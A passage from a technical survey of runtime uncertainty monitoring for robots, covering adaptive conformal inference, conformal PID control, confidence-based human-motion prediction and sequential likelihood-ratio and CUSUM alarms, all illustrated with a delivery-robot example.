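An operator can combine two alarms by acting when either one goes off or only when both do. Römer and colleagues' system requires both an unfamiliar input and uncertain actions, each over a short period, because either can occur in a successful run. Requiring both means the combined false-alarm rate can't be higher than that of either alarm alone. In five simulated and real environments, the system was more accurate and gave earlier warnings than the methods they compared it with. But requiring both signals also means missing every failure that either one misses, so if the delivery robot required both novelty and observed error, it would never slow down on black ice.

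Averaging the scores is also unreliable. Vakalis gave disagreement and novelty equal weight, which slightly improved the ranking of errors for one family of models but made it slightly worse than disagreement alone for two others. The weights would therefore need testing again on each new model.

A signal that takes little computation can also trigger a check that takes more. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, a wheeled robot simulates its route in advance and stores the predicted positions. Every second, it compares its actual position with the prediction using the surprise index, the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the observed one. If the prediction is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one metre, a robot two metres from the mean has an index of about 0.05. When the index falls below a set threshold, the robot runs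 ten new simulations from its current position and reports how confident it is of finishing on time.

The comparison took 0.003 seconds and the full reassessment 46 seconds on average, so the robot could not run the full reassessment every second. A more sensitive threshold made the robot's reported confidence more accurate but used more computing time. The trigger is a form of observed error, scaled by the model's own uncertainty estimate, so if that estimate is too high, reassessment will be triggered too rarely.

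The researchers also ran ten demonstrations in which a box blocked the robot's path. The robot reported very low confidence, and one of the researchers, acting as supervisor, steered it around the box. A new assessment then showed very high confidence, and the robot finished the route by itself.

The delivery robot can reasonably use observed error to set the size of the circles, and novelty and disagreement as early warnings. How strongly it should respond to a warning depends on how often such warnings have preceded a wrong prediction and on how much harm an error would do. Suppose 1% of predictions are wrong when the novelty alarm is on. On the pavement, if we assign a loss of 50 to an error and 1 to a pause, acting has an expected loss of 0.5, so the robot should carry on. At a road crossing, where an error has a loss of 5,000, acting has an expected loss of 50, so the robot should wait.

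The robot has to estimate the 1% from its own record of warnings and outcomes. If carnival costumes set off the alarm all afternoon but people stay inside their circles, the estimate falls and the robot can ignore the alarm on the pavement. If half of those people start slipping, the estimate rises and the robot pauses. If black ice sets off no alarm, the robot still enlarges the circles, but only after its first few predictions have failed.

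## Moving the threshold after each observed outcome

A robot that enlarges its prediction circles after a miss needs a rule for how much to enlarge them and how fast to shrink them once its predictions improve. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès published in 2021, sets both with one formula. The formula uses only the record of hits and misses, so it needs no model of what has changed.

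### The rule and a worked example

The target miss rate α stays at 10%, but a working level, αₜ, now decides the size of the circle. The robot draws the smallest circle that holds at least a share 1 − αₜ of its 99 recorded errors. After each outcome it computes

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and γ is the step size.

Suppose the working level starts at 0.1, which gives the circle based on the 90th smallest of the 99 recorded errors, and γ is 0.05. A miss lowers the level by 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, to 0.055, and the next circle uses the 94th smallest error. A second miss lowers it to 0.01, and the circle uses the largest error. A third miss lowers it to −0.035. A negative level requires a circle that covers more than 100% of the recorded errors, which is impossible, so Gibbs and Candès define the prediction set as unlimited. Each hit raises the level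 by 0.005, so 27 hits in a row bring it back to 0.1.

Their experiments used γ = 0.005. The table compares the two steps for a robot that checks a prediction ten times a second.

| | γ = 0.005 | γ = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in αₜ after a miss | −0.0045 | −0.045 |
| Change in αₜ after a hit | +0.0005 | +0.005 |
| Misses in a row until the circle is unlimited | 23 (2.3 seconds) | 3 (0.3 seconds) |
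| Hits needed to return to 0.1 | 207 (20.7 seconds) | 27 (2.7 seconds) |
| Largest gap between average miss rate and target after T outcomes | 181/T | 19/T |
| Time until that gap is at most one percentage point | 30 minutes | 3 minutes |

These times do not include the one-second wait for each outcome, which delays every correction. Gibbs and Candès omit the extra 1 that split conformal prediction adds to n. With that 1 included, 21 misses would be enough at the smaller step.

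At either step size, it takes nine hits to undo one miss. This ratio depends only on α, and it holds the miss rate at one in ten. How fast the threshold moves depends on both the step size and how often outcomes arrive. At γ = 0.05, one pedestrian who stumbles for a third of a second can leave the robot with an unlimited circle and no path. At γ = 0.005, the robot could keep missing a sliding pedestrian for more than two seconds before its circle became unlimited. Gibbs and Candès applied the same 0.005 to share prices, with one outcome per trading day, so 23 misses in a row would take more than a month.

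Most shifts don't make every prediction miss. At the street festival, the miss rate rose from 10% to 30%. Suppose the miss rate stays at three times αₜ as the circles grow, so that the working level αₜ must fall to 0.033 to bring it back to 10%. On average, the excess over 10% then halves every 46 outcomes (4.6 seconds) with the smaller step and about every four outcomes with the larger one.

The rule worked well in Gibbs and Candès's tests. For the share prices where fixed 90% sets had failed, the hit rate over two-year windows stayed about as close to 90% as chance would allow. They also replayed the 2020 US presidential election count, predicting Joe Biden's votes in about 3,000 counties that reported from east to west. The fixed sets' hit rate dropped sharply whenever the count reached a new time zone, while the adaptive sets' hit rate stayed near 90%.

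### Why the average has to approach its target

The proof is short. When the working level is below 0, the prediction set includes every possible outcome, so the next outcome must be a hit and the level rises. When the level is above 1, the set is empty, so the next outcome must be a miss and the level falls. Each step moves the level by less than γ, so the level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.

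Now add up all T updates. The total change in the level is

final level − α₁ = γT × (α − average miss rate).

The left side can't be larger than max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ in either direction. Dividing by γT gives

|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ).

With α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, this is 0.905/0.005T, or 181/T. With γ = 0.05, it is 0.95/0.05T, or 19/T.

For the first 20 seconds, the smaller step's bound is uninformative because 181/T is larger than 0.9, the furthest the miss rate can be from 10%. The bound covers miss rates both above and below 10%, but an operator worried about accidents cares mainly about too many misses. Fang (2026), in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series*, points out that the bound on excess misses is much tighter, at (α + γ)/(γT) when the level starts at α. This is 21/T for the smaller step and 3/T for the larger one. However long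 the robot runs, the number of misses is therefore never more than 21 above 10% of its outcomes with the smaller step, or more than 3 above with the larger one.

The argument requires no assumptions about the pedestrians, the weather or the quality of the model. It would hold even if an opponent chose every outcome to make the robot's predictions fail. It relies only on the unlimited set and the empty set, which are also its weak point.

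### Moving the radius itself

The working level reaches the circle only through the list of recorded errors. If people on ice slip further than anyone in the list, the robot has nothing between its largest recorded error and an unlimited circle. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, avoid this by adjusting the radius q directly:

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + η(errₜ − α).

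The step size η is now in metres and is usually set to a tenth of the largest recent error. If that error is 0.8 m, η is 0.08 m, so a miss adds 7.2 cm to the radius and a hit removes 0.8 cm. On the icy pavement, where every error is 50% larger, the robot needs a radius of 0.75 m instead of 0.5 m. Four more misses than usual would increase the radius enough.

If no error exceeds b, the average miss rate stays within (b + η)/(ηT) of the target. This margin is 11/T for b = 0.8 m and 51/T for b = 4 m. The robot doesn't need a value for b, but the guarantee holds only if the errors have some limit.

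Angelopoulos and colleagues compared the two rules on Amazon's share price. With the default step sizes, both rules stayed roughly at 90% but drifted around it, and the original rule generally drifted more. With much larger steps, both stayed very close to 90%, but the original rule did this by frequently issuing unlimited sets, while the direct rule made far milder corrections. That is a good reason to use the direct rule in a robot that stops whenever its circle is unlimited.

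### Using more than the latest hit or miss

The direct rule resembles the proportional part of a PID controller, the device that holds a car at a set speed or an oven at a set temperature. It corrects for the present error (proportional), accumulated past error (integral) and the error's trend (derivative). Conformal PID control adds counterparts of the integral and derivative parts.

The method keeps a running total of errₜ − α, which is the number of misses so far beyond the permitted 10%. It passes this total through a function that stays small near zero and becomes very steep near a limit, then adds the result to the radius. Near the limit, the correction is large enough to force a hit. This extends the long-run guarantee to errors of any size, but allows unlimited sets again. In a test on Google's share price, Angelopoulos and colleagues deliberately chose a step too small to keep up,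 and the extra term steadied the hit rate for most of the series. The hit rate began to swing towards the end, partly because one bad month barely changes a total built up over eight years. They suggest totalling only the errors in a recent window.

In place of the derivative part, a second model forecasts how large the next error will be. This helps when the errors follow a pattern. During the winter of 2020–21, the 80% prediction sets in the official US four-week-ahead forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California missed the actual number eight times in ten weeks. With conformal PID control, they missed three times. The second model had access to the forecasts and deaths in all 50 states, so it could learn from errors made elsewhere. Similarly, a delivery robot might learn that its errors grow every afternoon when a school lets out. If the errors have no pattern, forecasting them only adds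 noise, and on some of the Amazon data it made the sets less stable.

Guo and colleagues adapted the proportional and integral parts, without the forecast, for their crowd-navigation robot.

All these rules treat a pedestrian one centimetre outside the circle the same as one two metres outside it. *Error-Quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adds a term that depends on the distance between the outcome and the edge of the circle. The term fades at extreme distances so that one extreme outcome does not inflate the circle. With the paper's example S-shaped function, the term is never larger than about 0.22. A miss can then add up to 1.12η to the radius instead of 0.9η, and a hit can remove up to 0.32η instead of 0.1η. The term therefore has a much greater relative effect on circles that are too large, which fits the paper's finding that the method gives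 tighter sets at the same hit rate.

Wu and colleagues also prove a short-run guarantee that, when α is 10%, at least nine hits follow every miss. But the proof requires a step more than twenty times the largest possible error. After one miss, the circle would be so large that the next nine outcomes could not fall outside it, and a robot on a pavement could not use a circle that large.

### Letting the record choose the step size

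The best step size depends on how fast conditions change, which the operator rarely knows in advance. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, Gibbs and Candès (2023) run several copies of the rule, each with its own step size γ. After every outcome, each copy gets a penalty based on how far its working level was from the level whose prediction set would have just contained the outcome. With α at 10%, the penalty for a set that was too small is nine times the penalty for one that was too large by the same margin. Copies with small penalties gain weight, and the method takes its next working level from a copy chosen at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

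After each outcome, the 2023 method also shares out a small part of the total weight equally among the copies. This lets a copy with a large step, which is useless during months of calm, keep enough weight to take over quickly when conditions change. An earlier method by Zaffran and colleagues gives old and recent outcomes similar importance. It can settle on the single best step in a steady environment, but it can be slow to respond to an abrupt shift after a long calm. The 2023 method adds two settings, one for how strongly penalties count and one for how much weight to share out. Gibbs and Candès found that one fixed choice of both worked well across many environments.

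Another approach has no step size. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (Liu, Dobriban and Orabona, 2026) treats the problem as an investment in two imaginary shares. With α at 10%, a miss multiplies the value of the first share by ten and wipes out the second, while a hit wipes out the first and multiplies the value of the second by 1.11. If exactly 10% of outcomes are misses, both shares have the same average return. If misses are more common, money staked on further misses grows, and so do the circles. The algorithm spreads its money over every possible fixed split between the shares, giving most weight to the splits that would have earned most so far. On real and simulated data, Liu and colleagues report consistently better trade-offs between set size and hit rate than with earlier methods.

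### Recomputing the old errors

*Practical Advantages of Online Conformal Prediction for Data Streams* (2026) observes that most of this research adjusts the threshold and takes the prediction model as given. Some systems also retrain the model as they run, which makes the recorded errors a problem because each one reflects the model as it was when it made that prediction. After a shift, a retrained model may predict well again while its record is still full of large errors from when it predicted poorly, so the circles stay too wide.

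*Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift* (Jun and Ohn, 2026) describes a method, first released in 2025, that recomputes past errors after each outcome. For every case in a recent window, it calculates how large the error would be if the current model had been trained on all the other cases. Doing this directly would mean retraining the model hundreds of times per outcome. For some models, retraining is unnecessary because the error with a case left out equals that case's ordinary error divided by 1 − s, where s measures how strongly the case pulls the model's prediction towards itself.

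In one simulation, the relation between inputs and outcomes changed abruptly after 250 of 1,000 cases. With the old errors unchanged, the prediction sets contained the outcome 95.5% of the time and had an average width of 4.13. With recomputed errors, they contained it 90.5% of the time, close to the 90% target, and their average width was 2.89, or 30% less. Both versions used the same model and update rule. The unadjusted version was over-cautious on average, so a robot using it would still slow down when it didn't need to, long after it had relearned the street.

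The shortcut works for kernel ridge regression, which predicts from a weighted combination of past cases, and for similar models. It does not extend directly to the large neural networks that many robots use. The window size strongly affects the results, and the computing time per outcome grows with its square. Jun and Ohn used a window of 250 cases.

### What an average over time allows

All these guarantees concern an average over a long period, so they can hold even when the system is dangerously unreliable for a minute. Suppose the robot has run for an hour, with 36,000 outcomes and a miss rate of exactly 10%. It then turns onto black ice and misses 23 times in a row. The hourly average rises by less than 0.1 percentage points. Fang similarly notes that one failure can barely change an average over several months but dominate the average for the week in which it occurs.

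An easy hour can even make the burst of misses longer. If pedestrians are unusually predictable, the robot's circle contains them more often than the target requires, and the working level rises. Suppose it reaches 0.4, where the circle holds only 60% of the recorded errors. That circle is large enough for the easy street, but on ice the robot with γ = 0.005 could miss 89 times in a row, for nearly nine seconds, before its circle became unlimited.

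Fang proves that no method that issues finite sets can keep the chance of a miss below 10% at every step if the shift can be of any kind and come at any time. The robot has to draw its circle before it sees the outcome, and a shift at that instant can put the pedestrian anywhere. Fang's method instead controls the average chance of a miss, with high probability and at every moment of the run. It must begin with unlimited sets, for at least the first nine predictions at α = 10%, because a single early miss would exceed the allowance.

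Useless prediction sets can also satisfy the guarantee. A robot could repeatedly draw nine unlimited circles and then an empty one, and miss exactly 10% of the time without looking at any pedestrians. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) make this objection to long-run averages in general in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*.

The original rule can fall into nearly this pattern by itself. Suppose people slip on ice, so that every new prediction error is larger than all 99 recorded ones, and the robot never updates its list. At a working level of 0, it draws its largest finite circle and misses. The level falls to −0.0045, and nine unlimited circles bring it back to 0, where the robot misses again. The miss rate is exactly 10%, but the robot can't use any of its circles, because the finite ones always miss and the unlimited ones exclude no location. Either adding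 recent errors to the list or adjusting the radius directly would break the cycle.

Gibbs and Candès (2023) discuss a milder form of this criticism, which Bastani and colleagues had raised. The working level might swing from well above the right value to well below it, and the two kinds of error would cancel out in the average. Gibbs and Candès report that their self-tuning method did not swing this way in their experiments. An operator can check for such swings by plotting the circle sizes and the miss rate over short windows.

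### The price of a tight average

Larger steps give a tighter bound on how far the average can be from 10%. But Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) prove in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that, beyond a certain point, holding the average closer to 10% makes the predictions worse when nothing has changed.

A perfect forecaster would draw circles that each have exactly a 90% chance of containing the pedestrian. Over 10,000 independent outcomes, it would average 1,000 misses, with a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 × 10,000) = 30. The rule with γ = 0.05 guarantees a total within 19 of 1,000, but the perfect forecaster's total would fall outside that range about half the time. To stay inside it, the rule has to correct for luck by drawing circles that are too large after an unlucky run and too small after a lucky one.

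Gui and colleagues consider every method that keeps the average miss rate within κ/T^β of its target after T outcomes, whatever the sequence, where κ is a constant. Using independent data with no shift, they count the disagreements between such a method and a perfect forecaster, meaning the times when one scores a hit and the other a miss. Even with no constraint on the average, disagreements must grow at least as fast as √T, because the method has to learn the right radius from limited data. If β is at most ½, the constraint need not make this worse. If β is above ½, disagreements must grow at least as fast as T^β, so forcing the average to its target faster than T^(−1/2) makes individual predictions less accurate.

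Adaptive conformal inference with a constant step has β = 1, the strictest case, and its working level never stops fluctuating. If its list of errors is accurate and outcomes are independent, the standard deviation of the working level is √(γα(1 − α)/2). At α = 0.1, this is 1.5 percentage points for γ = 0.005 and 4.7 for γ = 0.05. With the larger step, a circle labelled 90% will often have a true hit rate of 85% or 95%.

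A step that shrinks over time lets the radius settle, but Gui and colleagues show that it still disagrees with the perfect forecaster more than necessary. They reach the best possible rate with a method that uses ordinary split conformal prediction on all past errors, except when the running total of misses is about to break its bound. In that case, it issues an unlimited set to force a hit or an empty set to force a miss. In simulations of 250,000 outcomes, the method beat the shrinking steps at every setting they compared.

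That result applies when conditions do not shift, and the method would be a poor choice for a robot on ice. With β = ½ and κ = ½, the bound permits about 95 excess misses after an hour with a miss rate exactly on target. The robot could then miss about 105 times in a row, for more than ten seconds, before the method responded. Split conformal prediction would hardly react in that time, since 105 new errors are few among 36,000 old ones. Gui and colleagues leave open how to keep the sets informative and accurate when conditions drift.

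Liang and colleagues give up the guarantee for arbitrary sequences. When their method detects a change in the errors, it discards the calibration data from before the change. Its accuracy stays close to the best possible at each moment, under both abrupt changes and gradual drift. However, the proof assumes independent outcomes, and ten checks a second on the same pedestrian are far from independent.

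### Choosing the step size and capping the radius

Gibbs and Candès (2021) derived the formula γ = √(2d) for the step size, where d is the average change in the ideal working level from one outcome to the next. If an event like the festival moves the ideal level by 0.067 every ten minutes, or once in 6,000 outcomes, γ should be about 0.005. If it happens every minute, γ should be about 0.015. They don't regard the formula as directly usable, because d isn't known in advance. The formula also treats a miss rate that is too low as equally bad as one that is too high. A larger step is preferable for a robot if an error is fifty times as bad as a pause.

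An upper limit on the step comes from the number of misses in a row, k, that should still leave a finite circle:

γ ≤ α / (k(1 − α)).

With a target miss rate of 10%, the step can be at most 0.011 if the circle is to stay finite through one second of misses (k = 10). With the 2% target, which came from weighing the harm of errors against the harm of delay, the limit falls to 0.002, and a step of 0.05 would make the circle unlimited after a single miss. Each miss at 2% also takes 49 hits to undo. Because a stricter target makes the robot react more strongly to misses and recover more slowly, it makes adjusting the radius directly more attractive.

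Operators should test several step sizes on recorded runs that include a shift, because the long-run guarantee holds for any positive step and so gives no basis for choosing one. *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026), which applies the rule to labelling cells, tested steps from a tenth to ten times its default and also notes that behaviour over a finite run depends on the step. It treats shrinking steps as more stable but not as generally better. They are dangerous for a robot because a step that shrinks in proportion to 1/t^0.6 is 0.2% of its original size after an hour, and the robot then barely reacts to ice. One compromise is to let the step shrink while conditions are stable and reset it when they change. Wu and colleagues note that the long-run bound still holds if resets are rare and the step never becomes too small.

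The measure of error matters as much as the size of the step. In the share-price study, Gibbs and Candès divided each error by the predicted volatility. When they used the raw error instead, the hit rate swung much further from 90%, and a larger step only partly corrected this. A delivery robot could similarly divide each error by the person's speed, so that meeting a runner after a slow walker does not look like a distribution shift.

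The radius also needs a cap. Once a circle blocks the whole pavement, the robot has to stop, and a larger circle only takes longer to shrink again. If a 2 m radius blocks the pavement, 2 m is a sensible maximum. The cap should apply to the stored radius as well as the drawn circle. Otherwise, with η = 0.08 m, five more seconds of misses would push the stored value to 5.6 m, and the robot would need 45 seconds of unbroken hits to return to 2 m. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) limits the stored value in this way. Its planner multiplies its error bounds by a scale factor that grows after a miss and shrinks after a hit, always between a fixed minimum and maximum. A minimum radius is useful too, since it stops an hour of easy predictions from shrinking the circles so far that they are too small when conditions next shift.

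Capping the radius removes the long-run guarantee, as Angelopoulos and colleagues point out for the original rule. The proof requires a set large enough to guarantee a hit, and a 2 m circle can't do that if people slide 3 m. Once the radius reaches the cap, the robot should therefore stop treating the circle as having 90% coverage and use its fallback until hits bring the radius down again.

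## Accumulating evidence that the model no longer fits

The update rules for the radius react to each miss, but they don't establish whether the model still describes the people around the robot. To find out, the robot can compare how probable its observations are if the model fits and if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is the probability of an outcome under one of these assumptions divided by its probability under the other. Multiplying the ratios of successive outcomes gives the total evidence.

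A robot can use this product to update its estimate of the model's reliability after every outcome, adjusting its predictions slightly each time. It can also leave its predictions unchanged and raise an alarm when the product exceeds a limit.

### A running belief about the model

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, developed the running belief for a small quadcopter that shares a room with a walking person. Their model assumes that the person is heading for a known goal. It gives each possible step u a value Q(u), which is higher the shorter the resulting route, and converts the values into probabilities:

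P(u) = e^(βQ(u)) ÷ (the sum of e^(βQ) over all possible steps).

A large β puts nearly all the probability on the best step, and β = 0 makes every step equally likely. Cognitive scientists use β to describe how rational a person is, but Fisac and colleagues use it to describe how well the model explains the person's movements. For example, someone who walks around a coffee spill is behaving sensibly, but their path looks irrational under a model that doesn't include the spill.

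The robot keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β. After every observed step, it multiplies each one by the probability of the step under that β, then rescales them to add up to 1.

Suppose the delivery robot's model predicts that a pedestrian will walk straight on, and each of four possible turns has a value one unit lower than the straight step. In the trusted model, β = 3.58, which gives the straight step a probability of 0.9 and each turn 0.025. In the distrusted model, β = 0, and all five steps have a probability of 0.2.

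If the robot starts with 90% trust, the odds in favour of the trusted model are 9 to 1. A turn is eight times as likely under the distrusted model, so one turn cuts the odds to 1.125 to 1, or 53% trust. A second turn cuts trust to 12%. A straight step is 4.5 times as likely under the trusted model, so three straight steps then raise trust to 93%.

The robot averages the two models' predictions, weighted by its trust in each:

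| Steps observed | Trust | Probability of a straight step | Probability of each turn | Steps in a 90% prediction set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90% | 0.83 | 0.04 | Straight and two turns |
| One turn | 53% | 0.57 | 0.11 | All five |
| Two turns | 12% | 0.29 | 0.18 | All five |
| Two turns, then three straight steps | 93% | 0.85 | 0.04 | Straight and two turns |

Fisac and colleagues repeat the prediction for each future time step, so when trust in the model is low, the predicted area spreads in every direction. The quadcopter rejects any path point with an estimated collision probability above 1%, so it stays further away from people it can't predict.

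The researchers tested the method by simulating the quadcopter's flight past 48 recorded walks by 16 people, and compared it with versions that fixed β at a low value (0.05) and a high one (10). When people walked straight to a known goal, all three versions performed similarly. When people had to avoid a coffee spill that the robot didn't know about, the adaptive version almost always kept a safe distance, while the other two came closer to the person and arrived later. When people walked to a goal missing from the model, all three kept similar distances, but the adaptive version was several seconds faster. The recorded people could not react to the quadcopter, so the test doesn't show how the method performs when people and robots adjust to each other.

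Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) report in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* that earlier robots using this approach had to move slowly and handled at most two people, because computing the predictions was slow. Their version simulates many possible walks in parallel on a graphics processor and updates its predictions 125 times a second, about 300 times as fast as an equivalent method on an ordinary processor. They tested it on a real robot among several people.

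### How quickly trust falls and returns

An optimistic starting belief delays detection. In the example with four turns, suppose the robot counts the model as wrong once its trust in the model falls to 10% or less. Detection takes two turns if trust starts at 50%, three if it starts at 90%, four at 99% and five at 99.9%.

Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, found the same effect in a simulated bookshop. They calculated the shortest time in which a robot could become 90% sure that its model didn't explain a person's movements, which was longer when the robot began with more trust in the model. The time also depended on where the person stood. With an even starting belief and an observation about every 0.45 seconds, it ranged from 0.9 to 2.7 seconds, or two to six observations. Detection was fast in the open space near the door, where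 a person who wasn't going to the door could walk directly away from it, but slow in a cramped corner, where any step that avoided the shelves might also have led to the door.

These detection times are best cases, in which the person moves in the most revealing way possible. Bajcsy and colleagues conclude that a robot should be more cautious around people in confined spaces. They also warn that a robot will react too slowly if it waits longer than the best-case detection time between replans.

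A long run of good predictions has the same effect as an optimistic start. If a pedestrian takes 20 straight steps, the odds in favour of the trusted model grow by a factor of 4.5²⁰, or about 10 trillion. If trust started at 90%, it would then take 16 turns to bring it below 50%. Fisac and colleagues avoid this by letting the belief slowly even out between observations, so that old evidence counts for less.

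Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, make the system gradually forget old evidence by mixing a small share of its starting belief back in at every step. If the delivery robot mixes in 5% of an even starting belief, its trust before each new step never settles above about 97%. Two turns then reduce it to 30%, however long the pedestrian has walked straight. Forgetting also speeds up recovery. After any number of turns, four steps of walking straight restore trust to over 90%.

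Nakamura and Bansal applied the method to a neural network that predicts the steering and acceleration of other cars. When trust in the network is low, the method widens the spread of predicted actions. In one scene, their simulated car approached an intersection at 21 metres per second while another car began a U-turn from the far lane. The network expected the other car to stay still or move slowly. With the trust estimate, the simulated car detected a possible collision 52 metres before the stop line and braked gently to a stop. Without it, the car detected the danger only 10 metres before the line, braked as hard as it could, and collided. The result was similar in a scene where another driver ran a stop sign. Nakamura and Bansal chose both scenes because they were rare in the network's training data, and tuned the lowest permitted confidence by hand on the same scenes.

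That lowest confidence also affects how quickly the robot regains confidence in its model. At the paper's setting of 0.03, a perfectly predicted action is 33 times as likely under full confidence as under the lowest confidence. At 0.3, it is only 3.3 times as likely, so recovery takes longer. A robot whose cautious predictions are only slightly wider than its normal ones may therefore stay cautious for longer.

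A robot that relies on its belief about β can also miss a failure that the model's possible steps don't include. If people on ice slide straight ahead but twice as far as usual, a robot that records only their direction will count every slide as correctly predicted, and its trust in the model will rise. It needs to include distances in its list of possible steps or check the circle separately.

### An alarm at a ratio of 20

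The robot can check the circle by tracking its hits and misses. Suppose its engineers compare the normal miss rate of 10% with a rate of 40%, which would mean that the model no longer fits. A miss is four times as likely at the higher rate (0.4 ÷ 0.1), and a hit is two-thirds as likely (0.6 ÷ 0.9). The robot keeps a running likelihood ratio that starts at 1. It multiplies the ratio by 4 after each miss and by 2/3 after each hit, and raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 20. Three misses in a row bring the ratio to 64, and two misses, a hit and another miss bring it to about 43, so either sequence sets off the alarm.

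The time to an alarm depends on how much evidence each outcome adds on average. Multiplying ratios is the same as adding their logarithms, so a miss adds ln 4 = 1.39 to the total, a hit subtracts 0.41, and the alarm sounds when the total reaches ln 20 = 3.0. If the true miss rate is 40%, the average gain is 0.4 × 1.39 − 0.6 × 0.41 = 0.31 per outcome, so the alarm takes about ten outcomes.

| True miss rate | Average change per outcome | Outcomes until the alarm |
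| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | +0.31 | About 10 |
| 30% (the festival) | +0.13 | About 23 |
| 25% (the icy pavement) | +0.04 | About 70 |
| 20% | −0.05 | At most a 60% chance that it ever comes |
| 10% (normal) | −0.23 | At most a 5% chance that it ever comes |

At a miss rate of 20%, predictions fail twice as often as the operator accepted, but the evidence still drifts downward because a typical run of outcomes is more likely under a 10% miss rate than under a 40% one. The evidence drifts upward only when the miss rate is above about 23%.

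*Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) uses the same calculation for a drifting classifier. With a false-alarm limit of 1% and average evidence of 0.05 per observation, the expected delay is ln 100 ÷ 0.05, or about 92 observations. It also notes that evidence stops accumulating if the classifier drifts in a different way from the one tested. To catch smaller shifts, engineers can test 10% against 20% instead, or spread the starting stake over several alternatives and add up the results.

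### Why the limit holds however long the test runs

An ordinary statistical test allows a 5% chance of a false alarm at one sample size, chosen in advance. If a robot repeated the test after every outcome, it would eventually raise a false alarm even if nothing had changed. A sequential test accounts for this repetition. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) defines it as a rule that can raise an alarm at any time while limiting the chance that it ever raises a false one. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid.

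The limit follows from an argument about betting. A gambler starts with €1 and bets everything on each outcome. A miss multiplies the money by 4, and a hit multiplies it by 2/3. If the miss rate is 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the gambler stops on reaching €20, the chance of ever getting there can't be more than 5%, because the gambler would then have more than €20 × 0.05 = €1 on average, which is impossible with fair bets. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, even in a run that never ends. This result is Ville's inequality. It also covers miss rates below 10%, since the average multiplier is then less than 1.

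The argument fails if the normal miss rate is slightly higher than the engineers think. With 99 recorded errors, the circle's true miss rate could easily be 14% instead of 10%. The average multiplier would then be 1.13, and the limit on false alarms would rise from 5% to about 16%. Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* that a model learned from limited data is almost certainly wrong to some degree, so an operator learns little from testing whether it is exactly right. Their monitors test against a range of acceptable models and use only bets that are fair or unfavourable under every model in that range. If the delivery robot's engineers accept any miss rate up to 15%, a miss multiplies the ratio by 2.67 and a hit by 0.71. At a true rate of 40%, the alarm then takes about 16 outcomes instead of ten.

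Another of their examples shows why a monitor may need more than the overall number of failures. A simulated agent moves left or right along a line, and its model predicts that 75% of moves succeed. Wind raises the success rate to 95% for moves to the right and lowers it to 55% for moves to the left. If the agent moves equally often in both directions, the overall success rate is still 75%, so counting failures doesn't reveal the wind. A monitor that can bet differently on each direction will detect it. The delivery robot could likewise bet separately on children and adults, since its overall miss rate can hide failures in one group.

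### Alarms that come too late

A false-alarm limit doesn't guarantee a timely warning. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested an alarm on a robot arm with a learned danger score that should not rise on average. The alarm was based on bets that the score would rise. They ran 180 trials with faults such as rotated movement commands or a constant push on the hand. The arm left its safe area in 83 trials without intervention, compared with 19 when the alarm could stop it.

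For this test, they set the limit low at the beginning of each run and raised it later, so that early evidence could set off the alarm sooner. This weakened the guarantee, raising the bound on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. No run without a fault set off the alarm. With a constant limit and the full 10% guarantee, the arm left its safe area in 40 of the 180 trials. In some failures, the arm left the area within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up to set off the alarm.

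A change that comes after a long calm period can take even longer to detect. Over 1,000 outcomes at the normal 10% miss rate, the logarithm of the delivery robot's ratio falls by about 226. If the miss rate then jumps to 40%, it takes about 740 more outcomes to reverse this fall and reach the alarm threshold.

A CUSUM chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954 and whose name is short for "cumulative sum", solves this problem by never letting the sum fall below zero:

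new sum = max(0, old sum + evidence from the latest outcome).

The calm period no longer delays an alarm, and a jump to a 40% miss rate takes about ten outcomes to detect whenever it happens. But the chart keeps restarting from zero, so it will eventually raise a false alarm. A limit of 20 guarantees an average of at least 20 outcomes between false alarms, which is far too few for a robot that works all day. A limit of 10,000 guarantees an average of at least 10,000 outcomes, and the average delay in detecting the jump rises only to about 30.

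Engineers can also set the limit from recorded runs. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) used only successful runs to set the limit for a CUSUM alarm on software agents that operate a desktop computer. At a false-alarm rate of 6.6%, the alarm caught 42% of failed runs, typically 31 steps before the end. Engineers have to set the limit again if ordinary runs change.

Other drift detectors compare recent errors with earlier ones, so they don't need a stated miss rate for either condition. One kind ranks each new error among the most recent ones. If the errors are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely, so the detector treats unusually high ranks as evidence of drift.

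### When ordinary outcomes set off the alarm

Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested a rank-based detector on five recorded data streams, including weather, traffic and electricity use. The detector monitored a filter that corrected the forecasts of large prediction models. With a 5% limit on false alarms, at most about 7 of 135 runs should have had one, but the detector fired in all 135, and in most it fired dozens or hundreds of times. On artificial streams of independent scores, the same detector fired in at most 1 of 60 runs.

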